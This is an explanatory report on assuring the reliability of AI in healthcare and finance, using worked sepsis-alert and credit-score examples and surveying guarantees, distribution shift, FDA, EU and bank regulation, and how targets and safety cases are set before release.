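# Assuring the reliability of AI in healthcare and finance: guarantees, monitoring and incident response

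## What it means to assure an AI system in a hospital or a bank

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to flag patients who are getting sicker, read scans and draft clinical notes. Banks use it to score borrowers, spot fraud and trade. Much of this AI is predictive, meaning it learns a pattern from past cases, then gives each new case a score or a category. Generative AI, which produces text or images, came to both sectors later. People find it harder to check because a clinical note, for example, has no single correct wording to compare it with.

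Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a claim about an AI system. The claim is usually about reliability, which is how consistently the system does its stated task, to a stated standard, under stated conditions. It must be specific enough to test, such as "the alert catches at least 80% of sepsis cases among adults on this hospital's general wards" rather than "the alert works". Trustworthiness is broader than reliability and also covers properties such as fairness, security and the ability to explain a decision. For example, a credit score could predict defaults very consistently while using postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. A safety case is a document that sets out the whole argument that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting.

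The evidence is usually split between the supplier, which knows how it built and tested the system, and the deployer (the hospital or bank), which sees what happens once the system is in use.

### Two worked examples

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Imagine a hospital that admits 50 patients a day, of whom 2% develop sepsis, and an alert that scores each of them. The alert catches 85% of the patients who develop sepsis; this share is its sensitivity. It correctly stays silent for 90% of the rest, which is its specificity. Over 200 days the hospital admits 10,000 patients, with these results:

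| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| No sepsis | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,150 | 8,850 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,150 alarms, 170 are right, which gives a positive predictive value of about 15%. On a typical day the nurses get five or six alarms, and on average fewer than one is real.

Only 15% of alarms are correct, despite 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, because sepsis is rare. Patients without it outnumber patients with it by 49 to 1, so false alarms for 10% of patients without sepsis far outnumber correct alarms for 85% of those with it. The share of alarms that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)), where *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *p* is prevalence (the share of patients who develop the condition). Here, perfect sensitivity would raise that share only to 17%, while raising specificity from 90% to 95% would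 raise it to 26%.

Real alerts behave much like the one in the worked example. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical-records company Epic Systems sells to hospitals. The study covered 31,951 hospitalisations around Boston, 3.3% of them with sepsis. When the researchers counted each hospital stay once, as the worked example does, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 14.5% of its alarms were right. This way of counting is flattering, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When they instead went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only about 4% of alarms were right, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

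The second example is a consumer credit score. Each month it ranks 10,000 applicants from safest to riskiest and sorts them into ten bands of 1,000. The lender approves 60%, the six safest bands. Defaults become known after one to two years, by which time the lender has granted another 72,000 to 144,000 loans on the strength of the same score. Treat a refusal as an alarm and the earlier measures carry over: sensitivity becomes the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender refuses, and specificity the share of good payers whom it approves. (The lender cannot observe either directly, since people it turned down never get the chance to default.)

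A lender also needs calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose the score gives band four a 3% chance of default. If about 30 of every 1,000 borrowers in that band default, the score is well calibrated there. Now suppose 60 default, and the default rate in every other band has also doubled. The bands are still in the right order, the lender would still approve the same people, and sensitivity is unchanged. But the lender has charged too little interest and set aside too little money for losses.

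Calibration is also a problem in hospitals. The Epic sepsis score goes from 0 to 100, but Tuttle and colleagues point out that it is not a probability, so a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that to catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan's hospital would have to raise the alarm at a score of 14, and the Emory hospitals in Georgia at 37 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

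### Five things people call a guarantee

Strictly, a guarantee is a claim that must hold if its stated assumptions hold, either always or with a stated probability. People who sell, buy, insure and regulate AI use the word much more loosely. It may refer to a mathematical proof, a probability bound, a test result, a certificate that an organisation followed a process, or a legal or commercial promise. Ranking these from strongest to weakest seems to be a mistake, because they differ in kind and share no common scale. Tan (2026) makes this argument about a similar set (deterministic checks, statistical gates and human approval) in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*.

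One way to assure an AI system is to prove mathematically that it stays within a safety limit. Vancomycin is an antibiotic with a narrow safe range: too much harms the kidneys and too little fails to treat the infection. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to choose a dose every 12 hours, and proves that the drug's concentration in the blood never passes the toxic limit, however long treatment lasts. The proof depends on the network never choosing a dose whose peak would add more than the gap between the current concentration and the limit. An automated solver checked this for every permitted combination of inputs, including ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. The paper then uses a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument, to extend the result to any number of doses. The concentration from earlier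 doses has already peaked and is falling when a new dose is given, so if each dose is safe, the whole sequence is.

A doctor who accepts the assumptions can therefore conclude "never", where most evidence supports only "rarely". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes this as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and here the guarantee depends heavily on them. The proof treats the body as one well-mixed container that clears the drug at a known rate. It also assumes that the patient swallows the dose, although hospitals give vancomycin for bloodstream infections through a vein because the gut barely absorbs it. Sirman and colleagues aimed to show that the method works and did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, and a network that gave every patient almost none of the drug would pass the same proof.

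Lenders want a credit score in which more debt never makes a borrower look safer, but a learned model can break that rule unless it is constrained. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) gives the example of customers with longer arrears receiving better credit scores, which would also give customers with short arrears a reason to delay payment further. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) shows that a common kind of scoring pipeline satisfies the rule by construction. Each summary of the borrower's history never falls when exposure rises, and the final model's risk score never falls when a summary rises. The lender can therefore expect the rule to hold for every applicant, including those unlike any in the data, but this guarantee does not show that the score is accurate.

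A probability bound allows errors but limits how often they happen. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi, 2026) studies AI that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. Its method returns a set of plausible grades instead of a single one, and uses labelled calibration images to size the sets so that at least 90% of them should contain the true grade, a percentage called the coverage. The bound depends on exchangeability, the assumption that past and new cases could come in any order without changing their joint probability. On images from the same collection, coverage stayed close to its target. On a separate collection, with the target still at 90%, it fell to between 63% and 68%, depending on the variant of the method. An eye clinic can expect about nine in ten sets to contain the true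 grade over a long run of patients like those in the calibration images, but the bound doesn't justify the same expectation for one particular patient or for patients with severe disease taken alone.

A test result records how a system performed under particular conditions. Wong and colleagues followed the Epic model through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and, with the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, found that between 13% and 26% of alarms were right, depending on the site. Those figures describe performance at those sites, in those months, under the team's definition of sepsis, and a twofold spread among four sites is a good reason not to assume the figure for a fifth. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) states that testing cannot provide formal guarantees, though it remains crucial. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao,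 Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, adds that developers mostly run pre-release tests in controlled environments that cannot account for real-world use. A statistician can turn a test result into a probability bound, but only by assuming something about how future cases relate to the tested ones.

Certificates of process cover how an organisation manages its AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, offers one for the responsible use of AI, with standards on governance, data management, bias, monitoring and training. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, the programme does not validate or certify individual products. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate.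 A patient there can reasonably believe that an outside body examined how the network manages its AI, but cannot infer from the certificate how many sepsis cases the network's alert misses. A bank can obtain a similar certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023), which sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system.

The last form of assurance is a promise that entitles its holder to a remedy. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reported that the two insurers would cover AI suppliers for up to €15 million of losses from defined performance failures. The policy pays when a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance, and Dennis Bertram of Mosaic told The Royal Gazette that the target is set separately for each system. In lending, Armilla's *AI Insurance* page advertises a warranty on a loan-decision model that MKIII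 sells to banks and credit unions, with compensation if accuracy drops below set thresholds. A credit union that buys the warranty may expect compensation if the model fails, but a borrower whom the model wrongly refused is not a party to the contract. Hospitals often get less, because suppliers commonly cap their liability at the price of the software licence, as 24x7's *Navigating AI Liability in Healthcare Technology Management* warns, and standard contracts rarely settle what happens when accuracy falls.

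### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a change after release in the cases an AI system handles or in how those cases relate to outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts it into three kinds.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but a patient or borrower with given inputs faces the same risk as before. For example, a hospital might begin to admit many more people in their seventies and eighties. In the Boston data, the Epic model's specificity was 91.1% for patients aged 34 to 69 and 67.8% for those over 69, so the same software would give an older ward far more false alarms. A lender experiences covariate shift when it launches a phone app and attracts younger applicants with short credit histories.

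In label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, but the characteristics of people with and without it stay the same. Suppose a bad winter doubles the sepsis rate in the worked example from 2% to 4%. Sensitivity and specificity don't change, but 10,000 admissions now produce 340 true alarms and 960 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct rises from 15% to 26%. At a summer rate of 1%, it would fall to 8%. The model also becomes miscalibrated. If it was well calibrated before the shift, a patient it puts at 10% now has a risk of about 18%. In lending, label shift might begin when a rival lender tightens its rules and the people it turns away apply to the bank instead. More applicants will default, but the defaulters will look like those of previous years.

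Concept drift is a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. If a hospital adopts a new clinical definition of sepsis, a patient may now count as a case when one with identical readings would not have before. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* documents how much a model's measured performance varies with the definition. For a lender, a sharp rise in interest rates also causes concept drift. Applicants with the same income and debts as last year's now default more often because their other repayments have gone up.

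Real shifts mix these types. One of the outside collections that Hasan and colleagues used came from a different camera and also had severe disease in about 18% of its images, compared with 5% in the training set. A shift affects the five kinds of guarantee differently. Tan's one-way rule for credit scores survives a change of applicants because it holds for every input. A coverage bound is no longer guaranteed to hold, and a test result goes out of date. The process certificate remains valid, but it doesn't show that the system still performs well. The insurer may have to pay, and slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) cover covariate shift and concept drift alongside insurance for AI performance.

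### Why hospitals and banks face the same problem

In both sectors, a wrong output can do serious harm, such as damaging a patient's organs or hurting a family's chance of getting a home. Outcomes are known only later, after hours or days for sepsis and after a year or more for a loan. Both sectors answer to powerful regulators and buy much of their AI from outside suppliers. Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals used version 2 of the Epic model, and hospitals commonly install such tools without checking them on their own patients. This practice has a poor record. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites an outside check of one widely used proprietary sepsis model across 38,455 hospitalisations, in which the model detected 33% of cases and 12% of its alarms were correct.

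Healthcare and finance differ in how harm spreads. A bad sepsis alert can injure patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, but one patient's missed infection does not make the next patient sicker. Credit scoring is more like the sepsis alert than like trading, because its errors build up loan by loan over months. Trading systems react to each other's prices. On 6 May 2010, a large automated sell order from a program far simpler than modern AI helped set off selling by other firms' programs. The main US share indices fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast.

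## What regulators ask for

Almost no regulators demand strict guarantees, though people who build and buy AI for hospitals and banks often believe they do. No text in this section requires a mathematical proof. Medical regulators ask for evidence that a product does more good than harm. Bank supervisors ask for, or just recommend, a careful process for building and checking models. A few rules specify a level of performance, but only for narrow tasks such as measuring blood sugar.

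The texts also differ in legal force. Statutes and regulations are binding, and an authority can penalise a firm that breaks them. Guidance explains how an authority interprets the law or what it considers good practice, and a firm may take another approach that satisfies the law. How much freedom this gives a firm depends on the authority. A company that ignores official guidance on medical devices still has to persuade a reviewer before it can sell its device, whereas US bank supervisors promised in April 2026 not to criticise a bank merely for departing from their guidance on models.

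### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, based on the legal standard of "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Under FDA regulations, a device is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended. It is effective if the evidence shows that a significant portion of the target patients will get clinically significant results. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold, so for the sepsis alert in the worked example, the FDA would have to weigh 170 cases caught against 30 missed and 980 false alarms. An alert with lower sensitivity might have a better balance of benefits and risks if it interrupted nurses far less often.

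The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Makers of most Class III devices must prove that the device itself is safe and effective. Most AI devices instead go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different safety questions.

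A new kind of device with no predicate can take a separate route, called De Novo, and then serve as a predicate itself. The FDA authorised Prenosis's AI tool Sepsis ImmunoScore this way in April 2024, so the maker of a later sepsis alert can use it as a predicate. Because the later device is judged against its predicate, a weak predicate can lead the FDA to clear another weak device.

The FDA does set numerical accuracy requirements for some types of device. Makers of continuous glucose monitors that feed readings to insulin pumps must show, with 95% confidence, that more than 87% of readings fall within 20% of the true blood glucose level. This binding rule works because a laboratory can measure the true level within minutes. An equivalent rule for sepsis alerts would be much harder to write because doctors disagree about the definition of sepsis.

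In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on what makers of AI-enabled devices should include in their applications. It recommended describing the model and its training data, reporting test results for different groups of patients, and planning how to monitor performance after release. It set no minimum accuracy, and FDA guidance does not bind companies, even in final form.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

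Generative AI fits this system badly because users can type anything, the answers vary, and the device may change when another company updates the underlying model. The FDA has nevertheless cleared at least one narrow product. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), UpDoc, which combines a conversational front end with a fixed clinical protocol, gained 510(k) clearance in December 2025.

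On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The FDA stressed that the paper was neither draft nor final guidance, and did not address whether the agency already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. In its briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington interprets the paper as keeping the existing standard of evidence.

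The paper starts from a risk grid with two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which has four levels: giving information without directing any action, giving information that directs an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

In some of the FDA's examples, as listed by Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy sits low on the grid, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care sits high, even though the software only gives information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. An instruction is still an instruction if the software adds "talk to your doctor". The FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that opens with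 general information can drift into telling the patient what to do.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the grid resembles ISO 14971, the medical device standard that rates risks by probability and severity. On Lenz's reading, a more independent tool gets less oversight, so its wrong outputs are more likely to cause harm. That is true if the error rate stays the same. But a supervised tool that is often wrong could harm more patients than an autonomous one that rarely is, so a tool's position on the grid cannot replace a measured error rate.

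The FDA based its approach to measurement on how doctors are licensed. Examiners don't test a doctor on every case they might meet, and the FDA reasons that nobody can test an open-ended device that thoroughly either. A maker would first run benchmarks on the finished product, not just the underlying model. Innolitics counts ten elements, including how quickly the device recognises an emergency as a conversation unfolds, whether a user can push it outside its intended scope, and whether it answers consistently when someone rephrases the question. Overconfidence on contested medical questions would count as a safety failure.

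The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The FDA described five ways to do so, in rising order of rigour:

- running the device on the records of past patients
- shadow deployment, in which it runs in a live clinic but its outputs do not affect care
- trained actors playing patients
- clinicians judging its output on real cases
- a prospective clinical study, which the FDA says some devices might not need

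The FDA came closest to stating a required level of performance when it suggested comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Lenz objects that the FDA did not discuss how a maker should derive acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs vary and which may keep changing, and thinks this question should have come before the risk grid. This is a good objection, because benchmark scores cannot show that a device is good enough without a threshold agreed in advance.

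### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after

The FDA also asked whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device in exchange for more monitoring once it is on sale. The maker might rerun the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get regulatory clearance, strongly favours requiring less study before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one population, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. It adds that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything.

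In the sepsis alert example, patients would bear the uncertainty. Suppose a trial with 100 sepsis patients measures a sensitivity of 85%. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 78%. The hospital sees about one sepsis case a day, so it would need more than three months to collect another 100. If the true figure is 78%, the alert would miss about seven more of those patients than the trial suggested. The hospital would learn of the misses only if staff also checked patients for whom the alert did not sound. The trade seems reasonable where errors are found quickly and do little harm, but much less so where an error may be fatal.

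Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it. The agency's older guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allowed data gathered after release to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. Current quality rules require makers to verify a device again when they change its design, but performance can decline without a design change.

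Lawyers disagree about whether Congress would have to act. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before release fit existing processes, while those for monitoring may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* concludes that the approach would "almost certainly" need changes to statute. Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft bill that would let the FDA review software modifications on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

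The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reported more than 500 responses with conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but says that the FDA has not given makers or reviewers a consistent way to place a device on them, so two companies could describe similar products differently. The Chamber also fears that sharp steps between categories would encourage makers to design around a boundary instead of reducing risk. It wants the grid to guide what evidence a maker gathers, but not to decide the device's legal class.

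The FDA suggested that software for patients may be riskier because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The Chamber replies that the risk depends on what happens between the output and the treatment, and that a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment differs greatly from one that tells a patient to change a dose now. It also objects to the word "competency" and would replace broad competency with tests of specific tasks, since a good general score might suggest abilities that nobody has tested.

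The Chamber represents device makers, among other businesses, and device makers would gain from a grid with fewer automatic consequences. Its complaint about vagueness is still valid, because Covington independently found that the FDA had not explained how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring or how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

Responses to an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices in use were similarly split over who should do it. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies opposed new requirements.

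Formal FDA guidance may be a long way off. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance came years later. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, told STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

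### Medical devices in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and binds manufacturers directly in every member state. A device must achieve the performance its manufacturer intends, and its risks must be acceptable relative to its benefits. Software must offer "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". Manufacturers choose what to claim for a device and must support those claims with clinical evidence.

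Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, the lower of two middle classes, and is Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis alert would probably be classified near the top of this scale. For Class IIa and above, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence or quality system before sale. The manufacturer must also monitor the device after sale and report serious incidents within fixed deadlines.

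In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The regulations are binding, but they derive from older EU directives that let manufacturers certify much of their software themselves. Amendments in force since June 2025 strengthened the duty to monitor devices after sale. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

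### Bank models in the United States

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance that had shaped how American banks manage their models. The new text is the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Model risk is the regulators' term for possible losses from decisions based on wrong or misused models.

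Under SR 26-2, a bank should start with a clear purpose for the model, test it on data from outside the development sample, have independent experts challenge it, and keep comparing its predictions with what actually happened. Banks generally validate a model before first use, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need may justify starting earlier, with limits on use or closer monitoring. The more a bank relies on a model, and the more important its purpose, the more rigorous the checks should be. Models bought from suppliers also need validation.

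The agencies let banks set their own performance thresholds. In the worked example, the bank would decide how far defaults in band four may rise above the predicted 3% before it recalibrates the credit score. A bank could choose a lax threshold and still follow a process that looks much like the one in the guidance.

The agencies also wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but added in a footnote that they may still act when poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or to unsafe banking. So an examiner who finds an unvalidated credit model needs to identify unsafe practice or a broken law to object, not just a departure from SR 26-2. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

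Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, remains binding. Under it, a lender that wants to use an applicant's age as a factor in a credit score needs a system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The lender must validate the system by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically, but the rule sets no error rate.

Trading is one area of finance where regulators do set a numerical threshold for model performance. The Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors from many countries agree common standards, has long tied the capital a bank must hold to how well its trading-risk model predicts losses. The model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three times in a trading year of about 250 days. From the fifth exceedance the bank must generally hold more capital, and the surcharge reaches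 its maximum at ten. Countries give the standard legal force through their own rules. This approach penalizes poor models without requiring banks to guarantee their accuracy.

### Generative AI in banks

SR 26-2 covers conventional credit scores, including those that use machine learning, but not generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks over several steps with some independence). The agencies called these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving", told banks to rely on their own governance in the meantime, and said they planned to ask for public input on banks' use of AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out the hardest problems themselves.

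The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order from the previous month, but the term includes everything the government used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars:

- Purpose is what the bank allows the system to do.
- Risk is what could happen if its output or action is wrong.
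- Control is how the bank prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions.
- Oversight is who monitors the system and who is accountable for it.
- Resilience is how the bank detects a failure, contains it and keeps working.
- Assurance is the evidence that the controls continue to operate effectively.

The evidence under the last pillar is about controls, so a bank could do well on that pillar with a model that is only moderately accurate.

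The OCC bases its scrutiny of an AI system more on the system's possible consequences than on its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may deserve more attention than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers, from human-controlled tools that expose no customer or financial data up to systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC set no fixed controls for any tier and that examiners may look more closely at credit decisions made in real time. The OCC also recognised that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or a supplier changes the model, according to Steptoe's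 *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

The National Law Review explains that the framework creates no new requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners can still use it to decide what to ask, so a sensible bank will prepare answers.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published SS1/23, its supervisory statement on model risk, in 2023. It took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the remaining risk. The PRA expects banks to assess themselves against the principles, plan how to close any gaps, and make a named senior manager responsible. SS1/23 is not a binding rule, but supervisors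 use it when they assess a bank.

Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. It covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and counts AI methods as models. A generative loan assistant that a bank runs in both New York and Toronto will fall under the Canadian guideline but not the main American guidance. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that would cover generative AI and AI agents. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Breaching the authority's guidelines is not an offence, but the authority considers how well a firm follows them when it rates that firm's risk.

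### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to both healthcare and finance. It classifies any AI system that scores individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment.

The supplier of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The supplier must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge the remaining risks acceptable. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it defined in advance. The system must also reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistent inputs.

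The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but it requires the supplier to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The supplier of the credit score in the worked example might declare that defaults in each band stay within one percentage point of the prediction, and a lender could then compare its own results with that. The Act goes further than SR 26-2 here because the supplier must commit to a figure in writing, although it chooses the figure itself. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Suppliers of credit scores can certify their own compliance, whereas a notified body assesses medical devices.

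These duties were due to start in August 2026 for credit scoring and August 2027 for AI in medical devices. An amendment in 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, and says the delay allows time to put the necessary standards and support in place. The delay matters for reliability because technical standards should define "appropriate" in terms a supplier can test.

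The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". AI that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically face high-risk duties if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. A sepsis alert is unlikely to benefit from this change, since a missed case can kill a patient.

The table below lists the main texts, with the duties that took effect or will take effect on each date.

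| Text | What it asks for | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to an existing device | Yes | In force |
| FDA rule on integrated glucose monitors | Stated accuracy levels, shown with 95% confidence | Yes | In force |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Test results by patient group and a monitoring plan | No | January 2025 |
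| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | Public answers to 26 questions | No | 18 August 2026 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Evidence that the device performs as its maker intends, with acceptable risks | Yes | Since May 2021 |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Safety and performance, with stronger monitoring after sale | Yes | Amended June 2025 |
| US Regulation B | Statistically sound, revalidated credit scores if the lender uses age as a factor | Yes | In force |
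| Basel trading-model test | Losses beyond the model's limit on about 1% of days, or more capital | Through national rules | In force |
| US SR 26-2 | A process for building, validating and monitoring models | No | 17 April 2026 |
| OCC examiner framework | Nothing new from banks; topics for examiners to consider | No | 4 November 2026 |
| UK SS1/23 | Five principles, self-assessment and a responsible senior manager | Supervisory expectation | Since May 2024 |
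| Canada E-23 | Model risk management that includes AI | Supervisory expectation | From 1 May 2027 |
| Singapore AI guidelines | An inventory and risk rating of AI uses | Proposed as guidelines | November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Risk management, testing against preset thresholds, declared accuracy | Yes | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in medical devices | The same duties, checked by a notified body | Yes | From 2 August 2028 |

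## Setting a reliability target and testing against it before release

Regulators rarely set a numerical reliability target, so the supplier and the deployer usually have to choose one. They state what the system is for and who will use it, list what could go wrong, set a tolerable rate for each serious error, gather evidence, and write down the argument that links the evidence to the targets. They should set the targets before anyone sees results, because a team that already knows its alert catches 78% of cases will tend to find reasons why 75% is enough.

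### From a use to a target

In the worked example, the statement of use might be that the sepsis alert prompts nurses on adult general wards to examine a patient for sepsis, in addition to their usual checks. This excludes children and intensive care, and it makes a nurse the person who acts on the alert. If the hospital later lets the software order blood tests on its own, that is a new use and needs new targets.

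Nurses, doctors and the staff who maintain the software can then list the ways in which the alert could contribute to harm:

- It misses a patient with sepsis.
- It sounds so often that nurses stop examining the patients it flags.
- It sounds after a doctor has already started treatment.
- The feed of laboratory results fails and patients go unscored.
- Nurses take silence as an all-clear and check quiet patients less often.

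An ordinary accuracy test would reveal neither the broken feed nor the false reassurance, since the model itself works properly in both cases.

A target for the software should come from an analysis of the larger system around it, here the ward, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) recommend in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Suppose the hospital decides that at most 1 admission in 1,000 should involve sepsis that both the alert and the nurses miss. Over 10,000 admissions, that allows 10 patients out of the 200 who develop sepsis. If nurses spot three-quarters of the patients whom the alert misses, the alert can miss 40 and needs a sensitivity of at least 80%. If they spot only half, it can miss only 20 and needs at least 90%. The alert in the worked example catches 85%, so whether it is good enough depends on how many of the patients it misses are spotted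 by nurses.

Staff may not do well on the cases the alert misses. Littlewood and Strigini explain that when separate teams write two programs for the same task, both programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Similarly, a patient with few of the usual signs is probably hard for both a model and a nurse to recognise. The hospital can estimate the overlap by running the alert on old records and checking how quickly staff recognised the cases it missed.

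The 1 in 1,000 target is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and current practice is the natural starting point for setting it. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

### Writing the safety case

A safety case for the alert would start with the claim that the alert is acceptably safe for prompting nurses on this hospital's adult general wards, alongside their usual checks. It would then break that claim into smaller ones that evidence can support.

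| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The alert catches at least 80% of sepsis cases | A trial run on the hospital's own patients, with clinicians reviewing the records | The reviewers recognise sepsis correctly, and future patients resemble these ones |
| It leaves fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 unscored | A log of every admission during the trial run | Failures on different days are unrelated |
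| Nurses examine flagged patients within 30 minutes | A pilot on two wards | Other wards have similar staffing |
| Nurses check unflagged patients as often as before | Counts of routine checks before and during the pilot | Habits do not slip after the pilot ends |

The assumptions column is often the most useful part of the table because each assumption could later turn out to be false. If the hospital opens a ward for patients in their eighties, for example, readers can see which claim needs new evidence.

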